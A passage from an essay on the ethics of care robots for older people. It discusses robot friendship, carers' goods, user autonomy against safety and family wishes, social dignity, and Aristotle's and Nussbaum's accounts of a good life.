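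Wang and colleagues tested whether people share Sparrow's intuition. They gave 146 American adults short stories about someone's treatment of a robot, which ranged over ten levels from very bad to very good, and asked them to rate the person's virtue and how permissible the action was. Bad treatment lowered people's opinion of the person about as much as good treatment raised it. If Sparrow's intuition were widespread, bad treatment should have had the larger effect. On a ten-point scale, the average virtue score was about 3.1 for the worst behaviour and about 7.9 for the best, equally far from the midpoint.

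The result is weaker than it looks, because people's answers to the three questions about permissibility were barely consistent with one another. Their reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A survey also can't settle whether kindness to a robot is a virtue, but it can count against Sparrow's impression, from presenting his work at conferences, that his intuitions are reasonably widely shared.

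### Robots as friends

Aristotle thought that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if they had every other good. He distinguished three kinds of friendship by what each person values in the other. Friends of utility are useful to each other, like neighbours who share lifts to the shops. Friends of pleasure enjoy each other's company. Virtue friends admire each other's character and wish each other well for the other's own sake. Virtue friendship is the best kind, but it is rare because it requires good people and takes a long time to develop.

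He also thought that friends must have goodwill towards each other and know that they do. He therefore denied that anyone can be friends with wine, because wine can't return a person's love and it would be absurd to wish it well, except in the sense of wanting it to keep so that one can drink it.

The philosopher John Danaher nevertheless thinks that robots could be virtue friends. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he set out the opposing argument. Friends in this Aristotelian sense must share interests and values, present themselves honestly, be equals, and interact across a range of settings and activities. Critics hold that no relationship with a robot can meet these conditions. Danaher accepted that lesser friendships don't need all of this, since he would enjoy tennis just as much with a partner who was lying to him about his own job and family.

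Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, replies that it is reasonable to regard robots as possible virtue friends. People cannot look into a friend's mind, so they infer that he wishes them well from what he says and does over many years. Danaher's main argument is that if this evidence is enough for a human friend, it should be enough for a robot that behaves the same way. Equality is a smaller obstacle, since human friends are seldom equal in everything either.

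The disputed premise is that consistent friendly behaviour is enough for goodwill, or at least enough to justify believing in it. Critics who think goodwill requires someone who actually cares will say that a robot could behave perfectly and still have none. Danaher can answer that these critics never check for actual caring in people. But people have other evidence about each other. The first widower knows that his brother has a brain like his own, grew up in the same house, and wasn't designed by anyone to seem fond of him. With a robot, he knows that a company designed it to seem friendly, which explains its behaviour without any goodwill.

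Present robots fall well short of even Danaher's own standard for friendship. A good friend will tell you that you drink too much when he knows you'll be angry, and will come to the hospital when it is inconvenient. PARO, by contrast, repeats whatever behavior gets it stroked. An article in The Conversation notes that Danaher's standard is very high and that a robot able to meet it is still a considerable way off.

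Other writers set a lower standard for friendship. *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* defends the view that friendship comes in degrees, so people could already have some degree of friendship with a social robot. Maartje de Graaf, who evaluated human-robot relationships in 2016, is more cautious than Danaher. She considers robots as companions for particular tasks and doesn't claim that they can be virtue friends. Ruby Jean Hornsby, in a doctoral thesis, calls such relationships "quasi-friendships". She distinguishes users who are deluded into believing the robot is their friend from users who know it isn't and are playing an imaginative game. The two groups raise different ethical concerns.

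Danaher also makes a weaker claim, which is more useful for today's companion robots. He argues that even if robots can't be virtue friends, they can fill other friendship roles and can complement and enhance friendships between people. A robot can be enjoyable to play cards with, much as Danaher's tennis partner was enjoyable to play against. Strictly, Aristotle would want some goodwill even in that kind of friendship, but the widower still gets to play cards. Whether this enhances his human friendships depends on what he does afterwards. If he comes back to the club as a better loser, the robot has helped both his friendships and his character.

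### What caring does for carers

Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, argues that caring has moral value for the person who does it, and that this is missing from most writing on care robots. Most writers treat caring as a burden and ask how much of it a machine could take away. Vallor focuses instead on the internal goods of caring, a term from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre for goods that people can get only by taking part in a practice. He contrasted these with external goods, such as money, which people can get in other ways. A choir singer could earn the same money by waiting tables, but she can't learn to hold her line against the tenors without singing.

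One such good is empathy. Vallor argues that caring well trains it, because a carer has to notice another person's suffering, feel it and respond appropriately. Another is reciprocity. A woman who nurses her father learns what it means to be there for someone who was once there for her, and comes to expect that somebody will do the same for her. If a robot does all the nursing, her father may be clean, fed and comfortable, but she misses the chance to learn this, and the free time she gains doesn't make up for it.

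Vallor argues that care robots deprive carers of these goods in some contexts but help them sustain or enrich their practice in others. A daughter who has lifted her father four times in the night is probably too tired to learn much about empathy at breakfast. *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) cites studies in which overwhelmed and unsupported carers became less able to empathise with the people they looked after. A robot that did the lifting might protect the daughter's empathy, but one that also sat with her father at breakfast might leave her fewer chances to use it.

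Voinea and Wangmo extend Vallor's idea to paid work as well as family care. They argue that four conditions help make work meaningful, and for each one they ask how robots could affect people who care for older people.

| Condition | How a robot might help the carer | How it might harm the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Using and developing skills | takes over heavy or repetitive tasks; teaches technical skills | adds supervision and repairs; makes the carer's own contribution look smaller |
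| Developing virtues | leaves more time for empathy and patience | reduces touch and time together |
| Having a purpose | helps the carer meet people's needs | takes over the tasks that felt worthwhile |
| Combining work with the rest of life | gives the carer rest and time for other commitments | fills that time with monitoring and technical faults |

The benefits depend heavily on whether the robot saves time. Two reviews found that robots can reduce paid carers' physical workload, but studies of robots that help people eat, wash or move about found that carers still had to supervise. The most discouraging evidence comes from Wright's 2023 ethnography of Japanese care homes, where staff had to set up, move, clean and watch over the robots. Wright concluded that robots displace carers rather than replace them. A lifting robot called Hug reduced touch and closeness between staff and residents,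 and PARO reduced the time staff spent one-to-one with residents.

The lifting robot in the earlier example saves each carer an hour per shift, but Wright's evidence suggests that the work the robot creates may take up much of that hour, whatever the manager decides. A home can avoid some of this work by leaving PARO on a table and collecting it later, as in the Japanese trial with minimal staff involvement, but then staff miss the conversation the seal might have started.

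Voinea and Wangmo recommend that designers give robots the lifting and surveillance and leave work that needs empathy or judgement to people. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the same task often involves both. Washing someone is heavy, repetitive work, but it also gives a carer the chance to notice a bruise or hear about a bad dream. Family carers in one study they cite didn't want robots to touch the people they cared for. Carers are best placed to say which tasks they want to keep.

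The argument from carers' flourishing is also limited, because nobody should have to accept worse care so that a nurse can develop her character. Voinea and Wangmo mostly avoid this conflict by arguing that carers who find their work meaningful also give better care. That is often true, but if a resident would rather have a machine wash him, the carer's loss isn't a good enough reason to refuse.

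### Can a robot care well?

Vallor's argument is about carers and would hold even if robots cared perfectly. Some recent writers in care ethics, a tradition that starts from people's dependence on one another, argue that robots can't care well because they aren't vulnerable themselves. In *Care Norms and Carebots*, Respess (2026) describes empathy as a felt acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability. A human carer knows what it is to be in pain and will probably need looking after one day. A robot may correctly predict that a sympathetic expression is appropriate, but Respess thinks predicting the right emotion isn't empathy. If it were, a human who coldly faked concern would also count as caring well.

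This differs from the objection that robots can't return affection. Jecker's unconscious patient gives nothing back to the nurse, but the nurse could one day be in the same condition, and may treat the patient more gently because she knows this.

How much this matters depends on the task. A person with a broken hip can reasonably prefer a skilled but cold surgeon to a sympathetic but clumsy one. A woman talking about her dead husband may want a listener who could lose someone too. Respess doesn't rule out that robots might one day learn from experience as people do. In the meantime, he suggests treating them as apprentices to human carers, though he notes that carers aren't obliged to train their possible replacements.

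Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, examines how care work changes when machines do part of it. She uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's four phases of care: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and seeing how the person responds. With a robot, Kimani argues, noticing becomes sensing, responsibility becomes oversight, competence becomes optimisation, and responsiveness becomes adaptive feedback. The result resembles care, but the machine can't take responsibility. If it misses something, people tend to blame the nearest carer, even when the fault lies in the robot's design or in the decision to buy it.

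Kimani's main example is a person with dementia who becomes less agitated near a robot that detects distress and responds with soothing sounds and movements. Kimani says the calm hides the loss of a human carer's relational work. Being calm is better than being agitated, so the example alone doesn't show that the person with dementia has lost anything. But she would lose something, as well as the carer, if she were agitated because of a toothache. The robot may soothe her every afternoon for a week without anyone looking in her mouth, while a carer who had to sit with her might have found out why she was upset. A robot that alerted someone whenever her distress kept coming back would prevent much of this loss.

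### Whose idea of a good character?

A robot meant to improve people's character has to be designed around some idea of good character, usually its maker's. A thirty-year-old engineer may think that an eighty-year-old woman should be sociable, active and cheerful, but she may have been solitary and sharp-tongued all her life and see nothing wrong with it. Using a robot to improve her would impose someone else's ideal on her for her own good, which is a clear case of paternalism.

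One reply comes from Cappuccio and colleagues' view that technology always embeds values, whether or not anyone intends it. A robot that chats whenever its owner is bored already encourages some habits and discourages others, so its maker might as well choose good habits to encourage. This is right, but it doesn't justify every attempt to change people, because a maker can avoid encouraging bad habits without setting out to reform anyone. Makers' own ideals may also be flawed. Voinea and Wangmo report that developers often assume older people are frail, passive and unable to manage their own care. In a conference address, Vallor criticised imagined futures that show people living well with robots but ignore the harm and neglect already built into robotics.

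The better reply is that people can choose the training for themselves. Cappuccio and colleagues write that robots can help us improve "if we decide that that is our goal". People already hire personal trainers and join Alcoholics Anonymous, and we don't usually think a trainer is imposing an ideal of fitness on a client who asked for it. Aristotle's condition also supports this reply, since a person who doesn't choose patience for its own sake isn't becoming patient.

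But the user's choice answers the objection only if she knows what she is choosing. Someone who selects a programme called "patience" may not realise that its designer counts every complaint as a failure, including justified complaints about cold food. She should be able to see and change what counts as progress, and to stop the programme when she likes without losing the robot's other help.

The reply also applies to fewer people than it seems to. The children who play with Kaspar didn't choose it, but adults have to bring children up somehow, and can hope that the children will later be glad of what they learned. That reasoning doesn't apply to a daughter who buys her father a robot to make him less irritable. He already has a character, and she could ask him whether he wants to change it. If he has advanced dementia, he may be unable to choose the training or to remember choosing it. The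 robot might still keep him calmer, which could be worthwhile, but his daughter should then judge it by his comfort rather than by whether his character has improved.

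## Putting the user's autonomy first, and deciding when people disagree

A robot could pursue a narrower goal than flourishing by helping its user do what she has decided to do and leaving the question of how to live to her. Sorell and Draper defend a view of this kind for older people who are frail and live alone but can still make their own decisions. Their view, developed for ACCOMPANY's version of Care-O-bot, normally ranks the user's autonomy above her safety and social life.

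In a footnote, Sorell and Draper reject flourishing as a standard for old age. They object that accounts of how members of our species flourish, such as Aristotle's and later Nussbaum's, favour certain stages of life. By such a standard, a woman of ninety whose strength is naturally declining looks like an unsuccessful forty-year-old. This is a good objection to a fixed standard of human functioning, but a weaker one to Coeckelbergh, who wanted people to ask what each capability means in a particular case. Sorell and Draper also take their own values from the lives of able-bodied younger adults, but they mainly borrow the right to decide, which a person can keep as her body weakens.

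### Why autonomy comes first

A middle-aged man who depends on his daughter for meals and laundry can still go out with a woman his daughter dislikes. His daughter may tell him what she thinks, but few people would say the decision is hers. Sorell and Draper argue that anyone who wants to treat older people differently must identify something about old age that makes them less able to lead their own lives. Stiff joints don't do that, and neither does ordinary forgetfulness, since nobody takes decisions away from forgetful young people. Unless they are cognitively impaired, older people have the same right as other adults to make their own choices, including mistakes.

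The framework has six values, which the table paraphrases.

| Value | Roughly, being able to | If it conflicts with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | set one's own goals and choose the means | |
| Independence | carry out one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources | a person can make her own choices and still rely on others to carry them out |
| Enablement | get the means to carry out one's goals | how hard the robot may push depends on what the user agreed to when it arrived |
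| Safety | readily avoid pain and harm | safety wins if the harm is major, autonomy if it is minor or bearable |
| Privacy | act on one's choices unobserved | the two usually agree, so the robot shouldn't normally report to outsiders without permission |
| Social connectedness | see friends and loved ones regularly, and safely meet strangers one chooses to meet | the user decides whom to see, and may choose to see nobody |

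Autonomy conflicts most seriously with safety. Amanda and Noel Sharkey asked what a lifting robot should do if its user told it to drop her over a high balcony. Sorell and Draper agree that it should refuse, even if she is competent to make the request, because a robot normally couldn't tell whether she was. They add that people would expect a human helper who respected autonomy to step in when someone's life was in danger, since death and medical emergencies disrupt autonomy too.

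They argue that this does not mean safety should come first in general, because most threats to safety are much smaller. An older man may prefer a week of bruises to sitting still or using a walker, and people routinely let the middle-aged make similar choices. A fall that is minor at forty-five may be major at ninety, but they want the threshold for interfering to stay high, because an overcautious robot could leave him with few decisions of his own. He should therefore be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use the walker.

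Sorell and Draper rank social connection below autonomy because company, though it usually benefits people, can also expose them to busybodies. They therefore value contact with people the user has chosen, and accept that someone who dislikes everyone available might reasonably prefer to be alone.

The ranking is less secure for enablement. ACCOMPANY's partners in Siena designed a "mask" on the robot's tablet that shows displeasure when the user is impatient, to keep up her social skills. Sorell and Draper think such a feature might be justified as therapy even if she doesn't like it much, provided designers have consulted groups of older people and the robot still adapts to her. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their view, because a competent woman of forty wouldn't normally have to let a household device correct her manners on the grounds that other women her age had been consulted.

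### What older people and carers thought

The project tested the framework in 21 focus groups with people who might use such a robot, in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were 55 older people aged 62 to 95, 30 informal carers such as relatives and friends, and 38 paid carers (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*).

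Each group discussed four invented people:

- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved more. She likes the robot's reminders to take her antibiotics, ignores its reminders to raise her leg, and isn't honest with her nurse about how much she moves.
- Frank, 89, is isolated. His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum, and he isn't keen.
- Nina, 70, has recovered from a stroke and is rude to her daughter and her carers, though not to her friends. The robot refuses to cooperate when she is rude.
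- Louis, 75, plays online poker through the robot and won't let it tell anyone when he falls. His daughters-in-law want to reprogram it to stop the poker and report the falls.

The older participants often sided with the person in the story. "If they say no it should be no," said one French participant. But they also looked for compromises, such as letting Marie finish her television programme before her walk. Many thought Frank's daughter could press him to try the forum, as long as he could give it up afterwards. One suggested pretending to have opened the forum by mistake. That goes beyond persuasion, because it would trick Frank instead of giving him a reason to try it.

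Some of them distinguished between encouraging a person to do something and making the alternative impossible. Draper and colleagues compare this to the difference between weak and strong paternalism. Philosophers often define weak paternalism differently, as interfering only with choices that a person doesn't understand or isn't making freely. Both distinctions are useful for a robot. Before it decides how hard to press Marie to walk, someone should find out whether she knows that walking would help her ulcers.

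Opinions on Nina's case differed by country. The Dutch groups valued politeness more, even towards a machine, and were more willing to let the robot encourage it. More people objected in the other countries, and one British participant compared having to say please to a machine with being treated "like a three year old".

Participants disagreed with the philosophers most clearly over Louis's falls. Sorell and Draper say a robot shouldn't normally report a fall against the user's wishes, though it may sometimes have to. Many of the older participants accepted that Louis could try to get up by himself, but wanted the robot to call for help if he stayed down, even if he had told it not to. They disagreed about how long it should wait.

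The groups also gave more weight to carers than Sorell and Draper do, who put the burden of proof on carers who want to overrule an older person. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, report that after an earlier fall Louis lay on the floor for some time, got a bladder infection, and needed extra care from his daughters-in-law. Participants in all three kinds of group thought the carers' interests could count in a case like this. Some older people even thought his family had a legitimate interest in his gambling, because they might have to deal with his debts.

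This evidence is limited because most participants came from panels that already worked with the project, and they were judging an imaginary robot in somebody else's home. The researchers also wrote the stories to bring out conflicts among values they had already chosen, so it isn't surprising that the discussions focused on those values. The departures are more informative because nothing in the method favoured them.

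### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. For example, if the robot calls for help a quarter of an hour after Louis falls, it overrides one instruction but may keep him out of hospital or a care home, where other people would make many more of his decisions.

Without limits, though, this argument would justify almost any interference. Every walk that Marie refuses might shorten the time she can live at home, so a robot could nag her all day to protect her future autonomy. The argument is strongest when the interference is brief, the later loss of choice is likely and large, and no gentler method would work. Calling for help after a long fall meets these conditions. Blocking the poker site probably doesn't, since Louis could agree to a monthly limit instead.

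Jenkins and Draper defend some limits on gambling on different grounds, arguing that a carer's interest in not inheriting debt problems outweighs a "relatively trivial" interest in online poker. But in Britain a dead parent's creditors can generally claim only against the estate, so the children there mostly risk a smaller inheritance, which is a poor reason to control how a competent man spends his own money.

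A designer still has to turn such a limit into settings. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, distinguishes "opt in", "opt out" and "no way out" designs. An opt-in robot would call for help only if Louis asked. An opt-out robot would call unless he told it not to within a few seconds. A no-way-out robot would call regardless of what he said. Many participants wanted something close to opt-out for ordinary falls and no way out for long ones.

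### Three accounts of autonomy

"Respect the user's autonomy" is still an incomplete instruction, because philosophers disagree about what autonomy is. Suppose an 82-year-old woman takes a water tablet for her heart every morning, and it keeps her close to a toilet for several hours. One morning the robot reminds her to take it and she refuses.

On the simplest account, autonomy depends on what a person chooses now. If she knows which tablet it is and what may happen if she misses it, the robot should accept her refusal. It should answer any questions, stop asking her to take it, and not tell her son. Sorell and Draper mostly take this view, describing autonomy as choosing for oneself and acting on the choice. The account is attractive because the robot doesn't need a theory about who she really is, but it treats a refusal made in a temper exactly like one she has considered for a month.

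Other philosophers tie autonomy to a person's settled values. Formosa describes Harry Frankfurt's view that people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have, and Gary Watson's view that they must act on values they endorse on reflection. On these accounts, the robot's response should depend on why she refused. If she is going to her granddaughter's concert and has always put family before her health, her refusal fits her values. If she has just quarrelled with her son and is furious, the robot could ask again in an hour. Formosa imagines a robot that detects very strong emotion and delays a command with serious consequences until the person has had time to calm down.

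But the robot would have to know what her values are. ACCOMPANY's robot treated the user's routine as a guide to her preferences, and a routine may be only a habit. She may also have changed her mind. After twenty years of tablets she could sincerely decide that she has had enough, and software trained on those twenty years would probably take this for a lapse. (Advance wishes in dementia raise a harder version of the same problem.)

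Relational accounts hold that people need certain relationships to become and remain autonomous. Formosa explains that directing one's own life takes self-respect and trust in one's own judgement, which other people's recognition strengthens and oppression weakens. On this account, the robot should look at the circumstances of her refusal. Perhaps she has never told her doctor that the tablet keeps her indoors, because the appointments are short and he talked over her the last time she complained. The robot could offer to help her write down the problem and ring the surgery. Someone there may be able to move the tablet to the afternoon, which would give her an option she didn't have at breakfast.

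Of the three, this response seems the most useful to her, but it is also the easiest to abuse. A robot could also involve her relationships by ringing her son whenever she refuses something, and he may bully her into taking it, so the robot should ask her before contacting anyone. The robot also can't easily supply the recognition itself. Formosa suggests that a robot might foster its user's self-respect by treating her as an authority on her own life, but one of the studies he cites found that rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem, which is better evidence that robots can do harm here than that they can help.

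None of these accounts normally allows the robot to withhold her tea until she takes the tablet. The settled-values account could allow it if she had asked for that rule herself because she knows how she behaves in the mornings. Some focus group participants held a looser version of this idea, saying that anyone who agrees to have a robot should cooperate with it. Their view goes too far, because a woman who agreed to have a robot in her home didn't agree to everything it might do to make her take her tablets.

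In Britain, as in many other countries, a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. If missing a dose could kill a user, that is a strong reason for the robot to fetch someone who can find out whether she understands the danger, but it is not a reason to make her swallow the tablet.

### Social dignity

Autonomy is an awkward guide for people who can no longer make or express many choices. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021) propose social dignity as another narrow aim in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*. Social dignity is a person's sense of her own dignity, which changes with how others treat her. They contrast it with the dignity that every human being has and nobody can take away. Following the researcher Nora Jacobson, they divide social dignity into dignity-of-self, which is self-respect, and dignity-in-relation, which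 people convey in how they treat one another.

Most people learn as children to use the toilet and wash alone, so a stranger's help with these tasks can be humiliating. Felber and colleagues therefore recommend robots for these tasks, arguing that a robot could protect dignity-of-self because it would feel more like a tool than a witness. They would leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations to people. They prefer a robot that doesn't look human, since people feel more observed by one that does. They also want the user to be able to start and stop it. They acknowledge that no robot can yet lift a frail person out of bed, help her use the toilet and put her safely back.

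The proposal reverses what companion robots do now, which is mostly to talk and be stroked. It could be very welcome to someone who dreads the morning wash. But if a woman's carer is her only visitor, a robot that took over the washing would take away much of her company. Felber and colleagues recognise this danger, and because of it the boundary can't depend only on the type of task.

They also claim that dignity gives clearer guidance than well-being, capabilities or autonomy. Their argument against well-being is that drugs could keep frail people blissful until they died, and that this would be wrong. But this is an objection to hedonism, and an objective-list theorist would say that the drugged people were not living well.

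To show that the capabilities approach is indecisive, they imagine that Anna buys her grandmother Pepper, a humanoid robot, and then visits less often, though both of them enjoy the visits more. They say it is hard to tell whether the grandmother's capabilities have grown or shrunk, but that the robot is good for her dignity because it helps to maintain the relationship. Someone who cares about capabilities could say that the robot is good for her capability for affiliation for the same reason. Either way, the grandmother is still disappointed about the missed visits.

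Dignity's advantage is that it applies to everybody. A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to say whether she wants a robot, but she can still be ashamed when a stranger undresses her. Dignity also guides how a robot should behave where autonomy leaves this open. When the woman with the water tablet has visitors, the robot shouldn't announce across the room that it's time for her to take it.

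### Who has the last word?

In the examples so far, the user has mostly disagreed with her robot. Usually she is also disagreeing with another person, such as the doctor who prescribed the tablet or the son who set up the reminders.

Focus group participants largely thought that Louis's daughters-in-law should have consulted a professional before taking away his walking sticks to make him use a frame. Many also said that his sons should be the ones to talk to him, although the daughters-in-law did as much of the caring. Jenkins and Draper suggest that participants were giving authority to blood relatives. Some participants gave other reasons, such as that it would be easier for a man to lift Louis or see him naked. All the blood relatives in the story are men and all the in-laws are women, so it can't separate the effects of kinship and sex. Jenkins and Draper suggest reversing the genders.

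Paid carers worried that the robot could monitor the care they gave as well as the patient. One complained that somebody could program it "at all times to turn against me". Older people were the group most willing to let a robot pass health information to professionals, though some of them called this unethical.

If designers let relatives easily reprogram a robot, a domineering son can take it over, but a robot that nobody can reprogram will suit few of the people who live with it. Jenkins and Draper recommend that everyone negotiate the terms before the robot arrives. Sorell and Draper describe a robot that can tell its user from her visitors and gives more authority to the user's orders.

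It also helps to ask what each person has authority over. A physiotherapist knows better than Louis whether a frame is safer than sticks, but that doesn't entitle her to decide that he must use one. His daughters-in-law can decide how much care they are willing to give, and can tell him they will stop if he lies on the floor all night. That gives them a say in whether the robot calls them, but not in whether he plays poker.

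Owners have a different kind of power because they can take the robot back. Draper and colleagues think a provider could reasonably withdraw a robot if the user won't cooperate with the purpose she accepted it for. They point out that a person can be autonomous and still face hard choices. But Sorell and Draper note that when a robot with many functions is taken away, the user loses all of them. If Marie relies on hers for company, the threat of losing it because she won't walk puts great pressure on her. A fairer agreement would let her turn off the exercise programme and keep the rest, unless the provider needs the robot for someone else.

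### A poll about alcohol and junk food

The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, asked the public whether it should matter who owns a care robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports results from 325 responses. In one case, Emma, who is 68 and an alcoholic, is too unwell to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. In the other, Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke. He asks for junk food against his doctor's advice.

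More than three quarters of respondents said a robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. The numbers choosing "sometimes" and "often" hardly changed, so most of the difference came from "always" and "never". Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said a robot owned by someone else should never obey. Yet when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owned it, respondents split evenly.

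Robohub describes three attitudes in the comments. Some people put personal autonomy first, and often treated it as a matter of property. Others put the patient's health first, or wanted robots to do what was best for society. A third group wanted compromises, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the patient and doctor program together.

The poll is a weak measure of public opinion. The write-up doesn't include respondents' ages or how they came to take part. People who answer online polls about robot ethics are probably unusually interested in robots, and few are likely to need one to bring them drinks. Each respondent also answered for both kinds of owner, which may have encouraged them to draw a distinction. The even split on the direct question suggests that many weren't sure they believed in that distinction.

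A manufacturer could learn from a poll that buyers will be angry if a robot they paid for refuses their orders. A poll could also reveal a disagreement that engineers hadn't noticed or, as here, show that people respond to something they hesitate to defend. But even a perfect poll couldn't show that Emma's robot ought to refuse her. If ninety per cent of the public thought it should, they might be right, but they would need a reason other than how many of them agreed.

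Ownership isn't much of a reason either. A landlord who owns the fridge in a rented flat doesn't get to decide what the tenant keeps in it. But ownership may indicate who agreed to what. If a hospital lent Emma the robot to help her stop drinking, and she accepted it on those terms, the robot has some grounds to refuse. If an insurer put it in her home because she couldn't cook, it has far fewer.

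The poll also leaves out facts that matter more than ownership. Emma can't get the drink herself, so if the robot refuses, she can't have it, whereas a healthier woman could walk to the kitchen. Heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can also have seizures, so a refusal could endanger her. Emma, her doctor and whoever supplies the robot should agree in advance on what it will bring, and on how she can cut down safely if she wants to.

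### Is autonomy part of flourishing?

Someone who thinks robots should aim at flourishing can reply that the dispute with Sorell and Draper is unnecessary, because directing one's own life is part of living well. Nussbaum includes practical reason in her list of capabilities, and Aristotle thought virtuous acts had to be chosen. A robot that ran its user's life would then fail by the standard of flourishing too.

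This removes much of the disagreement. In the case of Frank and the fishing forum, a capability theorist wants him to have a real opportunity for company but doesn't insist that he use it. If he has tried the forum and had other ways to meet people, and still prefers to be alone, both sides can tell the robot to drop the subject.

But if autonomy is only one part of flourishing, other parts can outweigh it. Suppose Frank has never tried the forum and refuses to. Someone who values his friendships as well as his choices may decide a lot of pressure is worthwhile. For Sorell and Draper, his refusal settles the matter unless he is in danger of major harm. Both sides can agree that autonomy is part of a good life but disagree about whether to weigh it against other goods or treat it as a limit on what anyone may do for Frank's sake.

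Designers can't set a robot's goals by appealing to autonomy alone, though. Formosa retells the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit, whose only choices are to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear, now or a little later. Nobody interferes with his decisions, but he isn't autonomous, because he lacks an adequate range of options. The designers of Frank's robot decide which options it will give him. They can't offer everything, so they need some view about which activities are worth doing, which is a view about what makes a life go well.

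The two aims can therefore apply to different decisions. Ideas about flourishing are a good guide to what a robot should make possible, such as calls to old friends, a trip to the river, or an online forum. Once Frank has understood an offer and refused it, the robot should normally respect his autonomy and accept the refusal. It is less clear when the robot may suggest the forum again, because he might agree next time either because he has changed his mind or because he is tired of being asked.

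## Whether a good life can be a fixed target

Frank may want to join the fishing forum next spring, or he may never want to. A designer who programs his robot this year has to decide how much about a good life she can settle now. People who say that a good life is or isn't "fixed" can mean at least four different things:

- It is the same for everyone. Everybody needs sleep, for example, though a baby needs more of it than her grandfather.
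- It stays the same throughout a person's life. A woman may keep kosher from childhood to old age without thinking that her neighbours should.
- Someone could state it completely in advance. A couple who want a happy marriage can't do this on their wedding day, even if they go on wanting one for forty years.
- It is suitable for maximising, meaning that some quantity measures it and more of that quantity is always better. A recipe may state exactly how much salt goes into a soup, but the cook shouldn't add as much as she can.

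An argument for one of these assumptions may not support the others, and robots depend on them in different ways. A company that ships the same settings to every customer assumes that the aim is the same for everyone. If nobody can change the settings later, the company also assumes that the aim stays the same for life. A programmer who writes rules has to state the aim in advance, and a programmer whose software learns whatever behavior earns the most points needs a quantity where more is always better.

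### Aristotle's function argument

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, begins with the thought that every art, inquiry and action seems to aim at some good, and that some of these aims serve others. People make bridles for riding, and cavalry ride to help win a war. He thought such chains must end in something that people want for its own sake and for whose sake they want everything else. He called this final end *eudaimonia*, and tried to say what it is with an argument about function. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021) sets out its premises. In outline, the argument runs:

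1. What is good for a thing depends on its function, or characteristic activity. A good flautist is one who plays the flute well.
2. Craftsmen have functions, and so do eyes and hands, so it would be absurd if human beings had none.
3. The human function must be something distinctive. Plants also grow and animals also perceive, but only human beings live by reason.
4. Doing something well means doing it with the appropriate excellence.
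5. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, which is Aristotle's definition of *eudaimonia*.

The second step is the weakest. An eye has a function because it does something for the body, and a shoemaker has one because people want shoes, but it isn't obvious that a human being is for anything. Aristotle's defenders reply that he only means a characteristic way of living, as a botanist might describe how an oak lives without saying what it is for. The third step then has a problem, because forging banknotes is also unique to human beings. The usual answer is that people do almost everything for reasons, including forgery, and that living well means doing all of it for good reasons. This is plausible, but the designer still has to work out which reasons are good.

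The definition of virtue doesn't help much in specifying a good life. Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading modern follower of Aristotle, defines a virtue as a character trait that people need to flourish, and flourishing as living in accordance with the virtues. In *Selecting virtues*, Lombardi (2025) argues that this is circular, and that people who apply it rely on their own intuitions. One of his examples is Rosalind McDougall's argument that parents shouldn't select for a deaf child. She holds that accepting a child's characteristics is a parental virtue because those characteristics are unpredictable. Lombardi points out that unpredictability could just as well lead parents to try to control the outcome, so McDougall must already have assumed that a good life includes acceptance.

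Lombardi's own solution is to define flourishing as acting virtuously with and for others, and to identify virtues as traits that promote other people's well-being and autonomy. This gives a designer something to look for, such as whether a widower's calls benefit his brother, but she would still need to know what is good for the brother.

If the function argument works, the human good depends on human nature, so it is the same for everyone and stays the same for life. But Aristotle describes that good only in outline. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, stress his view that ethics allows only limited precision and that cases nobody foresaw will arise under even the best rules. They also reject maximising. They think a good life contains many different goods, including knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure, that no single value measures them all, and that a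 hard choice may have several acceptable answers.

Suppose a man has one free afternoon and could either visit his sister or finish a model ship. Neither choice has to be better than the other. Software that ranks everything on one scale could rate them exactly equal, but then ten extra minutes with his sister would make the visit the better choice, and such a small change doesn't seem enough to decide between them.

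Ober and Tasioulas call Aristotle's views on slavery and women "grotesquely mistaken". They think his general framework survives these errors, and they may be right. But a designer who accepts the framework could make her own errors when she works out its details.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's objections

Nussbaum's ten capabilities look more useful to a designer. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) argues that we can't judge whether a society is just without saying which capabilities matter most. Promoting freedom in general isn't enough, she says, because freedoms conflict, and some are trivial (riding a motorcycle without a helmet) or bad (an employer's freedom to discriminate). Freedoms also conflict when a son can reprogram his mother's robot, because this limits her freedom to use it as she likes. A designer has to decide whose freedom matters more.

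Nussbaum wants the list to apply to everyone, but she leaves room for disagreement in several ways. She states the items in general terms so that each society can make them more exact. Germany, for instance, might reasonably restrict speech in ways that wouldn't suit the United States. She also asks governments to secure opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. The Amish think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support a right to vote as long as nobody makes them vote. Finally, she calls the list open-ended and has changed it over time.

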